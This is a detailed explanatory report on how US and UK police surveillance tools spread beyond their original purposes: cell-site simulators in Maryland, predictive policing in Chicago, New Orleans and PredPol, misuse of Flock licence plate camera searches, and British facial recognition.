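A Baltimore police lieutenant told The Baltimore Banner in 2022 that the law had brought only "reporting and verbiage changes", because officers already established probable cause. In 2019, the state police had told the legislature's analysts that an earlier version of the bill would write existing practice into law.

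### Where things stand in 2026

Known use in Maryland has fallen. The state police used their simulator 50 times in 2015 and 35 times in 2020. They used it 27 times in 2024, including four emergencies, according to the Maryland State Police's *Report Required by Chapters 222 and 223 of the 2020 General Assembly* (2025). Baltimore reported 420 attempts to track phones between May and December 2020 but only 171 in all of 2021.

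Harris's successor, L3Harris, has left the market. Cushing, who covers surveillance for Techdirt, attributes the national decline mainly to warrant requirements and partly to newer phone networks and Supreme Court rulings.

Baltimore's figures suggest that changes in phone networks did more than the law to reduce use of the tracker. Four years after the Andrews ruling, police there averaged about 52 attempts a month (420 in eight months), compared with about 43 uses a month between 2007 and early 2015. The force may have counted attempts and uses differently, since one case can involve several attempts, but the figures show no collapse after police began needing warrants. Use fell sharply in 2021, the first full year of the new state law, but the police blamed 5G phones, which their ageing device could not track.

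New equipment could reverse the fall if old equipment caused it. In 2022, Baltimore approved the purchase of a $920,000 simulator from Cognyte. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, dates a contract for the same amount to 2025 in its entry *Baltimore Police Department*, so the purchase may have been delayed or the city may have signed a second contract. Baltimore County had a new simulator vehicle by December 2023. Cognyte's devices have also appeared in police SUVs elsewhere in the United States, according to Radauskas's *US police SUVs can sweep up every nearby phone signal* (2026).

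The Baltimore Police Department's draft policy, *Cell Site Simulators* (2024), would require detectives to get a supervisor's approval and then a court order to use the device, and technicians to delete bystanders' data within 24 hours. The emergency procedure covers people in danger and suspects in serious crimes, but the draft doesn't list qualifying offences for ordinary use.

Courts are still deciding the limits on simulator use. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) reported in July that a court had refused to let federal officers run a simulator for a month. In another 2026 case, a federal appeals court allowed evidence from a simulator that officers had used in Baltimore under a warrant from a Washington judge. The defendant argued that the judge had no power to authorise a search outside Washington. The court held that even if the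 defendant was right, the evidence was admissible because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith, according to DLG Learning Center's *A Ping Too Far*.

Outsiders may find it harder to tell whether use in Maryland rises again. The legislature set the requirement to publish yearly counts to expire on 30 September 2025, and the Maryland State Police archive lists simulator reports for 2023 and 2024 but none for 2025.

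## Did predictive policing keep to its original purpose?

Maryland police used cell-site simulators to find people they were already looking for. Predictive policing software estimates where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them, so that police can act beforehand.

In the history of predictive policing, police have changed how they treat the people a tool identifies without sharing the tool or aiming it at a different crime. A grid of users and purposes does not show this kind of change. For example, a force might begin by offering help to people at risk of being shot and later treat them as suspects. This is function creep but not necessarily downward migration, because the user and the seriousness of the crime stay the same.

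### Forecasting places and scoring people

Place-based forecasts rank small areas of a map. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a method for modelling earthquakes. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and burglary follows a similar pattern, because burglars often return to a house or street they know. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), applied the method to 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. Their formula for the expected rate of burglary at time t and map position (x, y) is:

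λ(t, x, y) = ν(t) μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

Here μ is the background rate in each place, and ν adjusts it for factors such as the season. Each past burglary k adds an amount g, which depends on how long ago and how far away it was. Nobody knows in advance which burglaries are "aftershocks", so the program starts by guessing the probability that each burglary triggered each later one. It uses these probabilities to estimate the terms of the formula, uses the terms to improve the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

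In the final fit, about 13% of burglaries were aftershocks of earlier burglaries, mostly at the same house. The researchers tested the model by using it to choose the riskiest 10% of map squares for each day of 2005. Those squares contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries, compared with 547 in the squares chosen using an existing type of hotspot map.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version of Chicago's person-based model, which scored individuals using only two numbers. The first was how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims. The second was how many victims were linked to them only through a shared fellow arrestee. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. The formula took no account of whether the person had ever been violent.

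A forecast about a place affects whoever is there when a patrol arrives, whereas a score stays attached to a named person, so other officials can look it up later and use it for another purpose.

### Chicago's list of 426 people

In 2012, Chicago's police department began using a series of risk models intended to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning someone who shoots or is shot. Federal grants for the models came to $3.8 million, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

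In March 2013, the department sent its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people. Each district was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone else with the maximum score, though headquarters adjusted the selection. Commanders were then expected to choose suitable ways to prevent violence.

The phrase "party to violence" covered both potential killers and potential victims, who need very different things from the police. The pilot's formula estimated only the risk of being killed, yet the department treated everyone on the list as a "person of interest".

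Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the list. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, watched 48 presentations at police performance meetings and found that two-thirds never mentioned it. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on the list. In one of the 22 districts, the commander and a charity that arranged services for former offenders visited people to warn them that they were in danger. Elsewhere, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain people on the list for longer, so enforcement was part of the programme from its first year.

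### What being on the list did

Saunders and colleagues could not run a randomised trial because the department would not choose people for the list at random. But it had left off some high-scoring people, who could serve as a comparison. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrest record and previous contact with police. The weighted group was equivalent to 273 well-matched people. The listed group still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for that separately.

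Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Murders in the city fell, but they had started falling months before the list came out.

The one clear difference was in arrests. Police arrested nine people on the list for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. After adjustment, being on the list made such an arrest 2.88 times as likely, but this estimate is based on very few arrests.

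The arrests are much more likely to have come from police using the list to look for suspects than from the list provoking violence. The department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. The extra police contact that came with being listed did not account for the arrests. The researchers knew the date of the shooting in only five of the nine cases, but one of those five happened before the list existed, so the list can't have caused it.

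Within a year, officers were using a list meant for preventing shootings to solve them. Saunders and colleagues thought this might have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. That is a fair point in favour of the new use, though the study measured arrests, not convictions.

The list was also poor at predicting who would be murdered. Only three of the 426 people on it were murdered that year, and 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on it. The murder rate among those listed, 0.7%, was still more than 200 times the 0.003% rate among Chicagoans without a criminal record.

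### Who could see the scores

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The growth was smaller than it looks, because the 2013 model had also scored many people who never made the list. More importantly, the department put all the scores on a dashboard that any of its staff could open.

The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent offence such as certain kinds of speeding. Someone with a gunshot wound but no arrest record got no score, a strange omission for a programme meant to protect potential victims.

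Police used the scores for both help and enforcement. They considered the scores when deciding who would receive a "custom notification", which was meant to connect people at risk with social services. But recipients could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where any outside agency with access to the reports could see them.

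Other agencies also received scores directly. The county sheriff gained access in 2015 and used the scores in programmes that included voluntary anger management for people in custody, so sharing sometimes led to more help. Prosecutors sometimes received defendants' scores with other records, and emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether people involved in shootings had scores. But senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

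The department did not monitor how its officers or the other agencies used the scores. Staff at the other agencies said they had received no guidelines. One district commander believed that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16% were confirmed members in the department's data.

Several senior officers believed that the scores were only for custom notifications, but the department's written orders also allowed their use in prosecution and gang enforcement. Those uses therefore did not breach the rules, though they arguably widened the scores' purpose.

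The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. Its federal grant had ended a month earlier, it had no plan to pay for the work from its own budget, and it had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the university team that built it. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General does not attribute the closure to any one cause, but money probably mattered at least as much as principle. The RAND evaluation, published in 2016, had not stopped the programme. The department said at the time that it was already using version five, and nobody evaluated versions two to five.

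### Palantir in New Orleans

In New Orleans, a similar programme ran for six years without most of the city's politicians knowing. Palantir, a data analysis company that started with money from the CIA's venture capital fund, gave the city free use of its software in February 2012. Winston revealed the details in a 2018 investigation published by Type Investigations and The Verge.

The idea came from James Carville, a political consultant and paid adviser to Palantir. The mayor signed the agreement as part of NOLA For Life, a campaign against murder that relied on private donations. Because the software was a gift, the deal did not go through public procurement or appear in the city budget. The council's president and the head of its criminal justice committee both said they had never heard of the deal. The council had no power to approve police contracts, but a budget item would have given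 members a chance to ask about it.

The New Orleans programme has a much clearer military background than Chicago's. The Pentagon had used Palantir's software since at least 2009 to predict where roadside bombs would be in Iraq and Afghanistan. Ronal Serpas, then the city's police chief, recalled that the company described its work in war zones when they first met. The first analyst to run the programme had worked for the CIA.

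The software searched for connections between people, addresses, cars, phone numbers and social media posts. Its sources included police notes of encounters with the public, even when no one was arrested. The analyst and his colleagues started with everyone shot in the city from 2011 to 2013 and followed the victims' connections to produce a list of about 3,900 people whom the police considered most at risk of shooting someone or being shot.

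The programme was designed to combine help and enforcement. Police and social services used the list to choose people for "call-ins". At these compulsory meetings, officials threatened people on probation or parole with full prosecution if they reoffended, and offered them training, health care and help finding work.

The two halves had different results. Between October 2012 and March 2017, 308 people attended call-ins. Thirty-two of them found work at some point through referrals, nine completed paid work experience and seven finished vocational training. Prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members in the 16 months to March 2014. Serpas said police used Palantir's software, among other tools, to identify gang members, though that does not show how many indictments depended on it. Call-ins became less frequent after 2014, but police kept using the software for investigations.

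Murders fell in the first two years, but the improvement then faded. Researchers who evaluated the call-in strategy found no significant fall in the targeted neighbourhoods that coincided with its start.

In 2016, a police analyst asked whether Palantir could help rank people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. One of the company's civil liberties engineers objected, citing the bad publicity over Chicago's scores and warning that numbers could give a false impression of certainty. A supplier can sometimes restrain its customer, though this one acted partly to avoid bad publicity.

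Two weeks after Winston's article appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement. By then, Palantir had tried and failed to sell Chicago a similar package for $3 million, and had sold predictive software to Denmark's police and intelligence services to identify potential terrorists. The company had taken its software from war zones to street gangs and then applied similar methods to terrorism, so the spread was not only downward.

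### Did PredPol come from the military?

The claim that PredPol came from the military is weaker. Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley* argues that the software originated in research on insurgents. In May 2006, the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, both professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), won a US Army grant for statistical work with applications to counter-terrorism. Brantingham later founded PredPol with George Mohler, the lead author of the burglary paper.

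An earlier civilian grant complicates this account. A $749,747 award from the National Science Foundation began in January 2006, four months before the Army's, and paid for models of crime hot spots and tests on data from police in Los Angeles, San Diego and Long Beach. The 2011 burglary paper credits both this award and grants from the Army and the Air Force.

Some of Truthout's own evidence suggests that ideas moved from policing to the military. It quotes a 2009 report in which the UCLA researchers told the Army that their work with Los Angeles police would yield new algorithms "for dealing with insurgents and terrorists abroad". In *Dynamic Models of Insurgent Activity*, the final report on a later Army grant, Bertozzi, Brantingham and Mohler (2014) said that police in more than 30 cities were already using their crime models and that the project had extended the ideas to insurgents.

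The core method of predictive policing came from seismology, and researchers developed it on burglary data, so police did not inherit a military tool. Military money did help to pay for the research, and the same people worked on both military and policing problems.

### From burglary to drugs and protests

PredPol's uses spread, and the evidence comes from the company's own prediction files, which journalists found on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million predictions covering 38 US cities and counties.

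Los Angeles police had first tested the method on property crime. By 2018, agencies were also receiving forecasts of robbery and assault, which are more serious than burglary, and of traffic and drug offences. Police in Piscataway, New Jersey, received almost 9,600 drug predictions. PredPol advised customers not to include drug offences, because officers have so much discretion over drug arrests. When The Markup asked why some included them anyway, the company replied that police agencies made their own decisions about how to use the software.

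The server also held predictions for private security firms. One user forecast oil theft in a Venezuelan field, and another forecast protests in Bahrain. The Bahrain forecasts are the most worrying of these uses because they applied a tool for predicting burglary to political activity, but nothing is known about what anyone did with them.

The investigation's main finding was that the neighbourhoods with the most crime predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the area as a whole in 32 of the 38 areas, and a higher share of low-income households in 27. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an average of five assaults a day. Police made 31 arrests there in the same period, four of them for assault or domestic violence.

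PredPol answered that its software used no demographic data and that these neighbourhoods reported more crime. It said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and so received duplicate predictions. Neither reply removes the concern that police who follow forecasts based on past reports will keep patrolling the same places. However, most agencies would not say whether officers had followed the forecasts, and The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests.

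Evidence on whether the forecasts reduced crime is mixed. Saunders and colleagues cite two field experiments. One, whose authors included developers of the software, found that it picked out risky places better than human analysts and reduced crime. The other tested a different forecasting programme and found no reduction in property crime.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol made in 2018 for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the predicted shift. An officer could therefore rely very little on any single prediction. The forecasts could still have been better than chance, because a burglary is unlikely in any one small square during a given shift. Plainfield's police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols.

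### Three kinds of change compared

| | Change of user | Change of purpose | Change of consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicago's list** | From police to the sheriff, prosecutors and mayor's office as well | Little: the focus stayed on violence | From preventive contact to suspect searches and tougher prosecution |
| **Palantir in New Orleans** | From the military to a city police force | From roadside bombs to shootings and gangs | Help and prosecution from the start, but call-ins dwindled |
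| **PredPol** | From US police to private firms and foreign users as well | From burglary to drugs, traffic, assault and protests | No known arrests resulting from a US forecast |

Chicago shows why the consequences of a score are worth tracking separately from its purpose. A rule limiting the city's scores to gun violence would have permitted almost everything that went wrong. A better rule would have specified what officers could do to someone because of a score.

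The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went further than Chicago in acting on predictions. Its deputies made more than 12,500 checks on a list of people it expected to commit crimes, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation summarised by The Markup. At least one in ten people on the list were children. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) describes how officers repeatedly visited the home of a boy with no serious offences, sometimes several times a day, until his family moved away. The programme had used school records to assess him.

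### What police use now

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Most of its customers seem to have left because the product was not useful. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had already stopped using it. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool", and a department in Massachusetts said it gave officers information they already had. Only the agency in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and income disparities.

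SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's remaining customers to its own patrol software. It said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. Before it closed, Geolitica was already selling cheaper packages that left out the daily forecasts and let police map their patrols and choose locations themselves. The police in San Ramon, California, took the cheapest one.

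Police still buy predictive tools, but often as part of broader data systems. Spitler reports that Palantir has marketed its Gotham platform to police as a way to pinpoint likely crime locations, and that other companies sell software that compiles information about possible suspects. German police have expanded their use of Palantir's software, although Germany's constitutional court has restricted this kind of analysis. British police are developing AI tools with Palantir to analyse mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

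Broad platforms like these, and language-model assistants too, lack the single stated aim that made it possible to check Chicago's list against later practice.

Prediction also continues at the federal level. According to a summary in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive, 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and other data to pick out drivers worth searching. The units pass the information to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

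## What do search logs show about police use of licence plate cameras?

Licence plate cameras leave better evidence of how police use them than Chicago's risk scores did. Anyone who searches the network run by Flock Safety, the dominant US supplier, must enter a reason, which the system stores. Campaigners, journalists and academics have obtained millions of these entries, mostly through public records requests.

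### How the network works

Garrett Langley, a recent engineering graduate, started Flock in Atlanta in 2017 after a string of smash-and-grab thefts in his neighbourhood. The first camera was an Android phone in a rainproof box. The company now has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and they record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Leasing a camera costs about $3,000 a year, which a small town can afford. Unlike the cell-site simulator, this network has no military past. Towns adopted it to deal with theft as well as violence, so searching for a stolen car is one of its original uses.

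Image-recognition software reads each passing plate and notes the vehicle's make, colour and distinguishing features, such as a roof rack or a broken window. An officer can type in a plate to see where and when cameras recorded it, or describe a vehicle without knowing the plate. One search in Dunwoody, Georgia, was for a "grey lexus sedan, no tag, passenger side damage", according to *Data update* by Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs and is critical of the camera company Flock. Officers can also put a car on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera sees it. Flock does not require a warrant for these searches or alerts.

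Each customer's cameras form a separate network. The customer can keep the data private or share it with chosen agencies, all agencies in the same state or within a certain distance, or police nationwide. Most police agencies share widely, so a single search can cover thousands of networks. Shops and homeowners' associations also lease cameras and can let police search the data.

### What a search leaves behind

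*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), describes two monthly reports that Flock gives its customers. The Organization Audit lists searches by the customer's own staff, and the Network Audit lists outsiders' searches of the customer's cameras. Each entry shows the user, agency, time, plate, period searched, number of networks covered, reason and any case number, but not the results.

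A search of 5,000 camera networks should leave an entry in each network's Network Audit, so a records request to one town can reveal searches by police across the country. Logs from Florence, Kentucky, listed 1.9 million searches in under three months, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Florence, KY Oct 2025–Jan 2026*. Reporters at the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism used records from one county to study nearly 150 of the state's agencies.

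A Flock log is unusually direct evidence of what police use the tool for, because it contains the officer's own words, written at the time of the search and usually before any outsider had asked for an explanation. The totals for British council surveillance and Baltimore's simulator show little about why those tools were used.

### School places, job applicants and loud music

The EFF's May 2026 analysis of millions of searches provides the fullest evidence of minor uses. Its most striking case is Buford City Schools in Georgia, a district of about 6,000 pupils with its own police. Between January 2025 and March 2026, its officers ran more than 375 searches to check where pupils lived, labelling them "residency verification" or "RV". These made up over half of their searches in that period, and three-quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some covered more than 5,800 networks, although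 they were meant only to check whether a family lived in the district.

Buford officials defended the practice, saying that the district is highly sought after and has continuing problems with residency fraud. Poole council had the same worry when it watched a family for three weeks. Buford's police ran about 25 residency searches a month, none of which required in-person surveillance.

Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches about pupils at five schools over three months in 2025. After EFF asked about the searches, the department looked into them and said officers had checked only forms they believed contained false information, not routine applications. It pointed out that parents are warned that a false statement of residency may be a felony. It also promised to record such searches more clearly.

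Flock's contracts limit police to "bona fide investigations" of crime. Looking into a suspected false statement could qualify, while routine checks on families would be much harder to defend. But Delhi Township did not say what evidence officers needed before they searched, or how often their suspicions proved correct.

EFF also found that five agencies had run a total of 22 searches with employment as the stated reason. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten of them, each covering 6,306 networks. Applying for a job is not grounds for suspicion, so these searches are the hardest to reconcile with the contract. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, had logged a similar reason, but their chief called it a "poor choice of words". The officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order that a background check had turned up.

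Officers at 26 agencies searched licence plate camera data because of noise, including house parties and loud exhausts. In some entries, they gave the reason only as "music". Some of these searches covered about 6,500 networks. Police commonly search thousands of networks even when they have no reason to think a vehicle has left the area, so the officers probably did not set out to search nationwide. A wider search can still reveal more of a driver's journeys.

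The period searched can also be out of proportion to the offence. *Disproportionate by Default*, Van Pelt's analysis for Have I Been Flocked, found that searches covered 18 days of a vehicle's movements on average. A search for a "fishing violation" went back 33 days, and one for a theft from a hardware shop went back a year. When the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, ran welfare checks, which usually involve no suspected crime, more than half of its searches went back at least a week. Van Pelt suspects that many officers accept a default setting.

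Police at many agencies use the network for minor matters, and some of them see nothing wrong with it. These findings do not show that such uses are common, because the 22 job searches are a tiny fraction of the millions of searches. In Buford, however, residency checks became the police's main use of the system, which a national average would hide.

### Protests and other sensitive searches

An earlier EFF study covered more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests. Nineteen of them searched in connection with the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest searches, and three agencies searched dozens of times for activists from an animal rights group.

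Officers often gave "protest" as the only reason for a search. But some searches were meant to protect demonstrators. An Arizona officer ran three searches over a "no kings rock threat", and police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at protests. Other searches may have followed crimes that the officer did not name.

Even 999 protest searches would be fewer than one in 10,000 of all searches. But frequency is a poor guide to the harm, because people may stay away from a demonstration if they think police will record who drove there.

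Another EFF analysis found that more than 80 agencies had used terms that stereotype Romani people in hundreds of searches. Many of those searches mentioned no suspected crime, and the agencies seem to have entered an ethnicity instead of a reason.

In May 2025, a sheriff's officer in Texas searched the national camera network with the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search appeared in the logs of Prosser, a small city in Washington state, even though abortion is legal there and the state protects people from searches for this purpose. According to the Institute for Justice, the woman's abusive partner had prompted the search. Later reporting revealed that officials had considered charging her.

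### From town police to Border Patrol

Data from local cameras has also reached federal agencies. UWCHR asked 48 police agencies in Washington state for their logs and sharing settings and reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions. State law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement, which concerns whether someone may stay in the country and is separate from criminal investigation. UWCHR found that immigration agencies had benefited from local cameras in three ways.

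At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with Border Patrol, an arrangement the researchers call the front door. Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it, which the researchers call the back door. They use "side door" for cases where a local officer runs a search as a favour. Someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches and gave the reason as "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). Police in other states ran thousands of searches that included Washington's cameras, with reasons such as "immigration".

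It is still unclear how Border Patrol gained access to police departments' camera data. Departments may have joined Flock's national lookup by ticking a box without realising what it allowed, or Flock may have given Border Patrol wider access than customers knew. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts, but in August 2025 Flock admitted to a pilot programme with Border Patrol's parent agency. Langley then said some public statements had been inaccurate, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Flock says the pilot has ended and federal agencies can no longer use its statewide or national lookups.

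Local settings affected how many immigration searches got through. Olympia and Mount Vernon shared data only with agencies inside the state, and their logs contained no immigration searches. Columbus, Ohio, found that about 15,000 of the 19.6 million searches of its cameras since November 2023 were immigration-related, or about 0.08%. WYSU (2026) reported an estimate that only 300 of those would have got through if the city's later restrictions had applied from the start.

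Some upward sharing, from local police to agencies such as the FBI, serves more serious purposes than most local searches. Under a 2025 Virginia law, federal and out-of-state police need a court order, warrant or subpoena to get plate data. Twenty Virginia agencies have admitted breaking the sharing rules since January 2026, and more than half of the breaches appeared to involve criminal investigations by outside police (All Virginia News, *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data*, 2026). After a shooting at Old Dominion University, for example, a local officer gave data to the FBI without an order. A prosecutor on the state's crime commission argued that lawmakers had meant to stop abuses such as stalking. In November the commission unanimously recommended an exception for imminent threats of physical harm.

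Border Patrol outranks a town police department, but the councils that leased the cameras could not question or punish its agents, and state limits on local police did not apply to it. Data can therefore pass to a higher-ranking agency that, by the five questions about accountability, is less accountable to the people being watched.

### Officers who tracked partners and strangers

Officers' misuse of plate readers for personal reasons is a separate problem. In early August 2026, The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators said the officer had spied on a current or former partner, a former partner's new partner, or a woman he wanted to meet. The Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*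 reports that the paper confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week.

The Institute for Justice's broader list grew from 197 incidents in early September to 279. It overlaps with the newspaper's count, so adding the two would count some incidents twice.

In one of the worst cases, an officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly looked up an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. A Florida deputy added an actress to a watch list and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. In San Jose, California, an officer searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that the department fired the officer but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate data.

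The logs recorded these searches, but often nobody at the department checked them. In Milwaukee, an officer's nearly 180 searches were discovered only after the victims entered their own plates on the website Have I Been Flocked, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The Georgia police chief who tracked his former partner told her he had looked her up once. She learned from the same website how often he had actually done so.

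Flock's supporters see the cases as evidence that the logs work. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of its investors, called the number "infinitesimally small" and said that the officers would otherwise have gone unpunished. The 46 Flock cases amount to about one in 3,000 of the company's 140,000 active users, but that rate includes only detected abuse, so the real rate must be higher. Departments that start looking for abuse tend to find more of it. Savannah fired six employees after using an optional Flock tool that flags odd searches, and Albany, also in Georgia, fired five. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job over 192 improper searches, said that nearly everyone there misused the system, though the police chief said an audit had found only one offender.

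### How much of the use is trivial?

Nobody knows what share of all searches is for minor matters, mainly because the reasons are so vague. A few logs offer partial answers.

| Log | Number of searches | What the reasons show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sample | More than 12 million | About 20% vague, such as "investigation"; protests under 0.01% | EFF |
| Norfolk, Virginia | 230,000 over two years | "cj", "stolen" and "inv" account for nearly a third | Institute for Justice |
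| Joplin, Missouri | Not published | 85% have a one-word reason; under 3% linked to a criminal case | The Washington Post |
| Columbus, Ohio | 19.6 million | About 0.08% related to immigration | WYSU |
| Buford school police | About 750 at most | Over half for school residency | EFF |

In the national sample, about 2.4 million searches had vague reasons, more than 2,000 for each search openly linked to a protest. If even a small proportion of these vague searches were related to protests, the estimate of protest searches would be far too low. The same applies to searches for noise complaints and job checks.

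Officers also enter vague reasons when they are working on serious cases. In July 2025, a driver in Norfolk sped away from police and struck an officer. Colleagues searched for the car nearly 900 times, giving reasons that included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "inv", "NPD" and "123", according to VCIJ at WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026). In a count of log entries, this one legitimate pursuit would appear as hundreds of searches, some apparently without a purpose. In Northampton County, a deputy ran more than 500 searches for "suspicious activity" or a "suspicious vehicle". The sheriff conceded that the wording was too general but said the deputy was working on drug cases.

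Some of the reasons police enter in the logs are false. A Wisconsin officer accused of tracking his girlfriend admitted labelling the searches as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. Officers who record their reasons candidly therefore look worse in the logs than those who disguise them. Buford's police wrote "RV" because they thought residency checks were acceptable. An officer who expected criticism could have typed "investigation" instead. The logs probably understate controversial uses, although Davidson's job check shows that they can also make a search look worse than it was.

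Virginia's experience suggests that legally requiring police to record the purpose of a search does not ensure that they record it clearly. The state's 2025 law requires agencies to record the specific purpose of each search and the type of offence, yet many of the vague entries that the reporters found date from after the law took effect. Cline (2026) reports in *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* that fewer agencies admitted breaches in the crime commission's second survey, but that commission staff still could not tell whether all agencies fully complied.

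The available logs are also not a random sample, because they come from places where someone asked for them and the agency agreed. In Washington state, Sedro-Woolley said it had no records to release because it had never run the reports. Five other cities refused to release Network Audits, arguing that the audits were not public records because staff had not reviewed them. Apparently, nobody in those six cities had been checking which outsiders searched the cameras.

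Search logs are also becoming less detailed. *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, by Have I Been Flocked, reports that Flock has removed officers' names and plate numbers from Network Audits. As a result, the number of different plates in Florence's logs fell from 66,642 in one week of November 2025 to four in one week of late December. Without these details, it is much harder for outsiders to spot an officer who keeps searching for the same car. Dunwoody's Network Audit gives no reasons for searches.

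Since early 2026, officers have also had to pick an offence type from a menu. This should make the data tidier, but outsiders learn less from a broad category than from a candid phrase such as "music". Flock has blocked some searches that mention immigration or reproductive healthcare in states that forbid such searches. If these entries become rarer, officers may have stopped running the searches or may just be describing them differently.

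### Crimes solved and people found

Flock says its cameras helped with more than 1 million criminal investigations in 2025. At 20 billion scans a month, that is roughly one investigation for every 240,000 scans. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that police credit the cameras with finding missing people, stolen cars and suspects in violent crimes. The cameras helped officers find the body of the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University, and Langley says they helped stop a man who had abducted a girl in Tennessee.

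Reporters can check individual cases like these against police and court records, but the total is much harder to verify. A search can help an investigation without solving the crime, and the logs leave out what each search found. A successful search also doesn't show whether police would have caught the suspect without it, although a quick result can matter a great deal when someone is in danger.

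Vehicle thefts in Virginia, where licence plate cameras are common, fell by 26% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while thefts nationally fell by 23%, according to Cardinal News. The small gap is weak evidence for or against the cameras' effectiveness, because police across the country use them too. UWCHR describes their effectiveness as disputed, citing three outside studies, and notes that an analysis by Flock's representatives found them very effective.

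Police departments could produce better evidence by matching searches to case outcomes, which would show how often searches helped and for which offences. This would hardly be possible in Joplin, where fewer than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case. Matching should become easier if Flock keeps its promise to require a case number for every search from January 2027.

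## Is police facial recognition moving from serious crime to routine use?

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people in real time. Police decide the purpose beforehand, when they choose whose photographs go on the watchlist, whereas American officers give a reason each time they search licence plate data. Officers can use the same camera van on a high street to look for murder suspects or shoplifters, depending on the watchlist, and the effect on everyone else who walks past is the same.

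### Live, retrospective and handheld

British police use facial recognition in three ways, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). In one of these, live facial recognition, software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares these with a watchlist. It immediately deletes images that match nobody on the list. If it finds a possible match, an officer decides whether to approach the person.

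In retrospective recognition, police compare a picture of an unidentified person, typically from CCTV or a phone, with custody photographs of people they have arrested before. In handheld recognition, officially called "operator-initiated", an officer uses a phone app to photograph a person in the street and search the custody photographs on the spot.

Live facial recognition scans far more bystanders than a handheld search does, but its watchlist limits what police can use it for. A handheld search involves one person and has no watchlist, so its purpose depends on why the officer took the picture.

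Retrospective searches are already routine. Police made 138,720 on the Police National Database in 2023 and 252,798 in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. By late 2025, the Home Office put the figure at more than 25,000 a month. The database includes millions of photographs of people never charged or convicted, which police have kept unlawfully.

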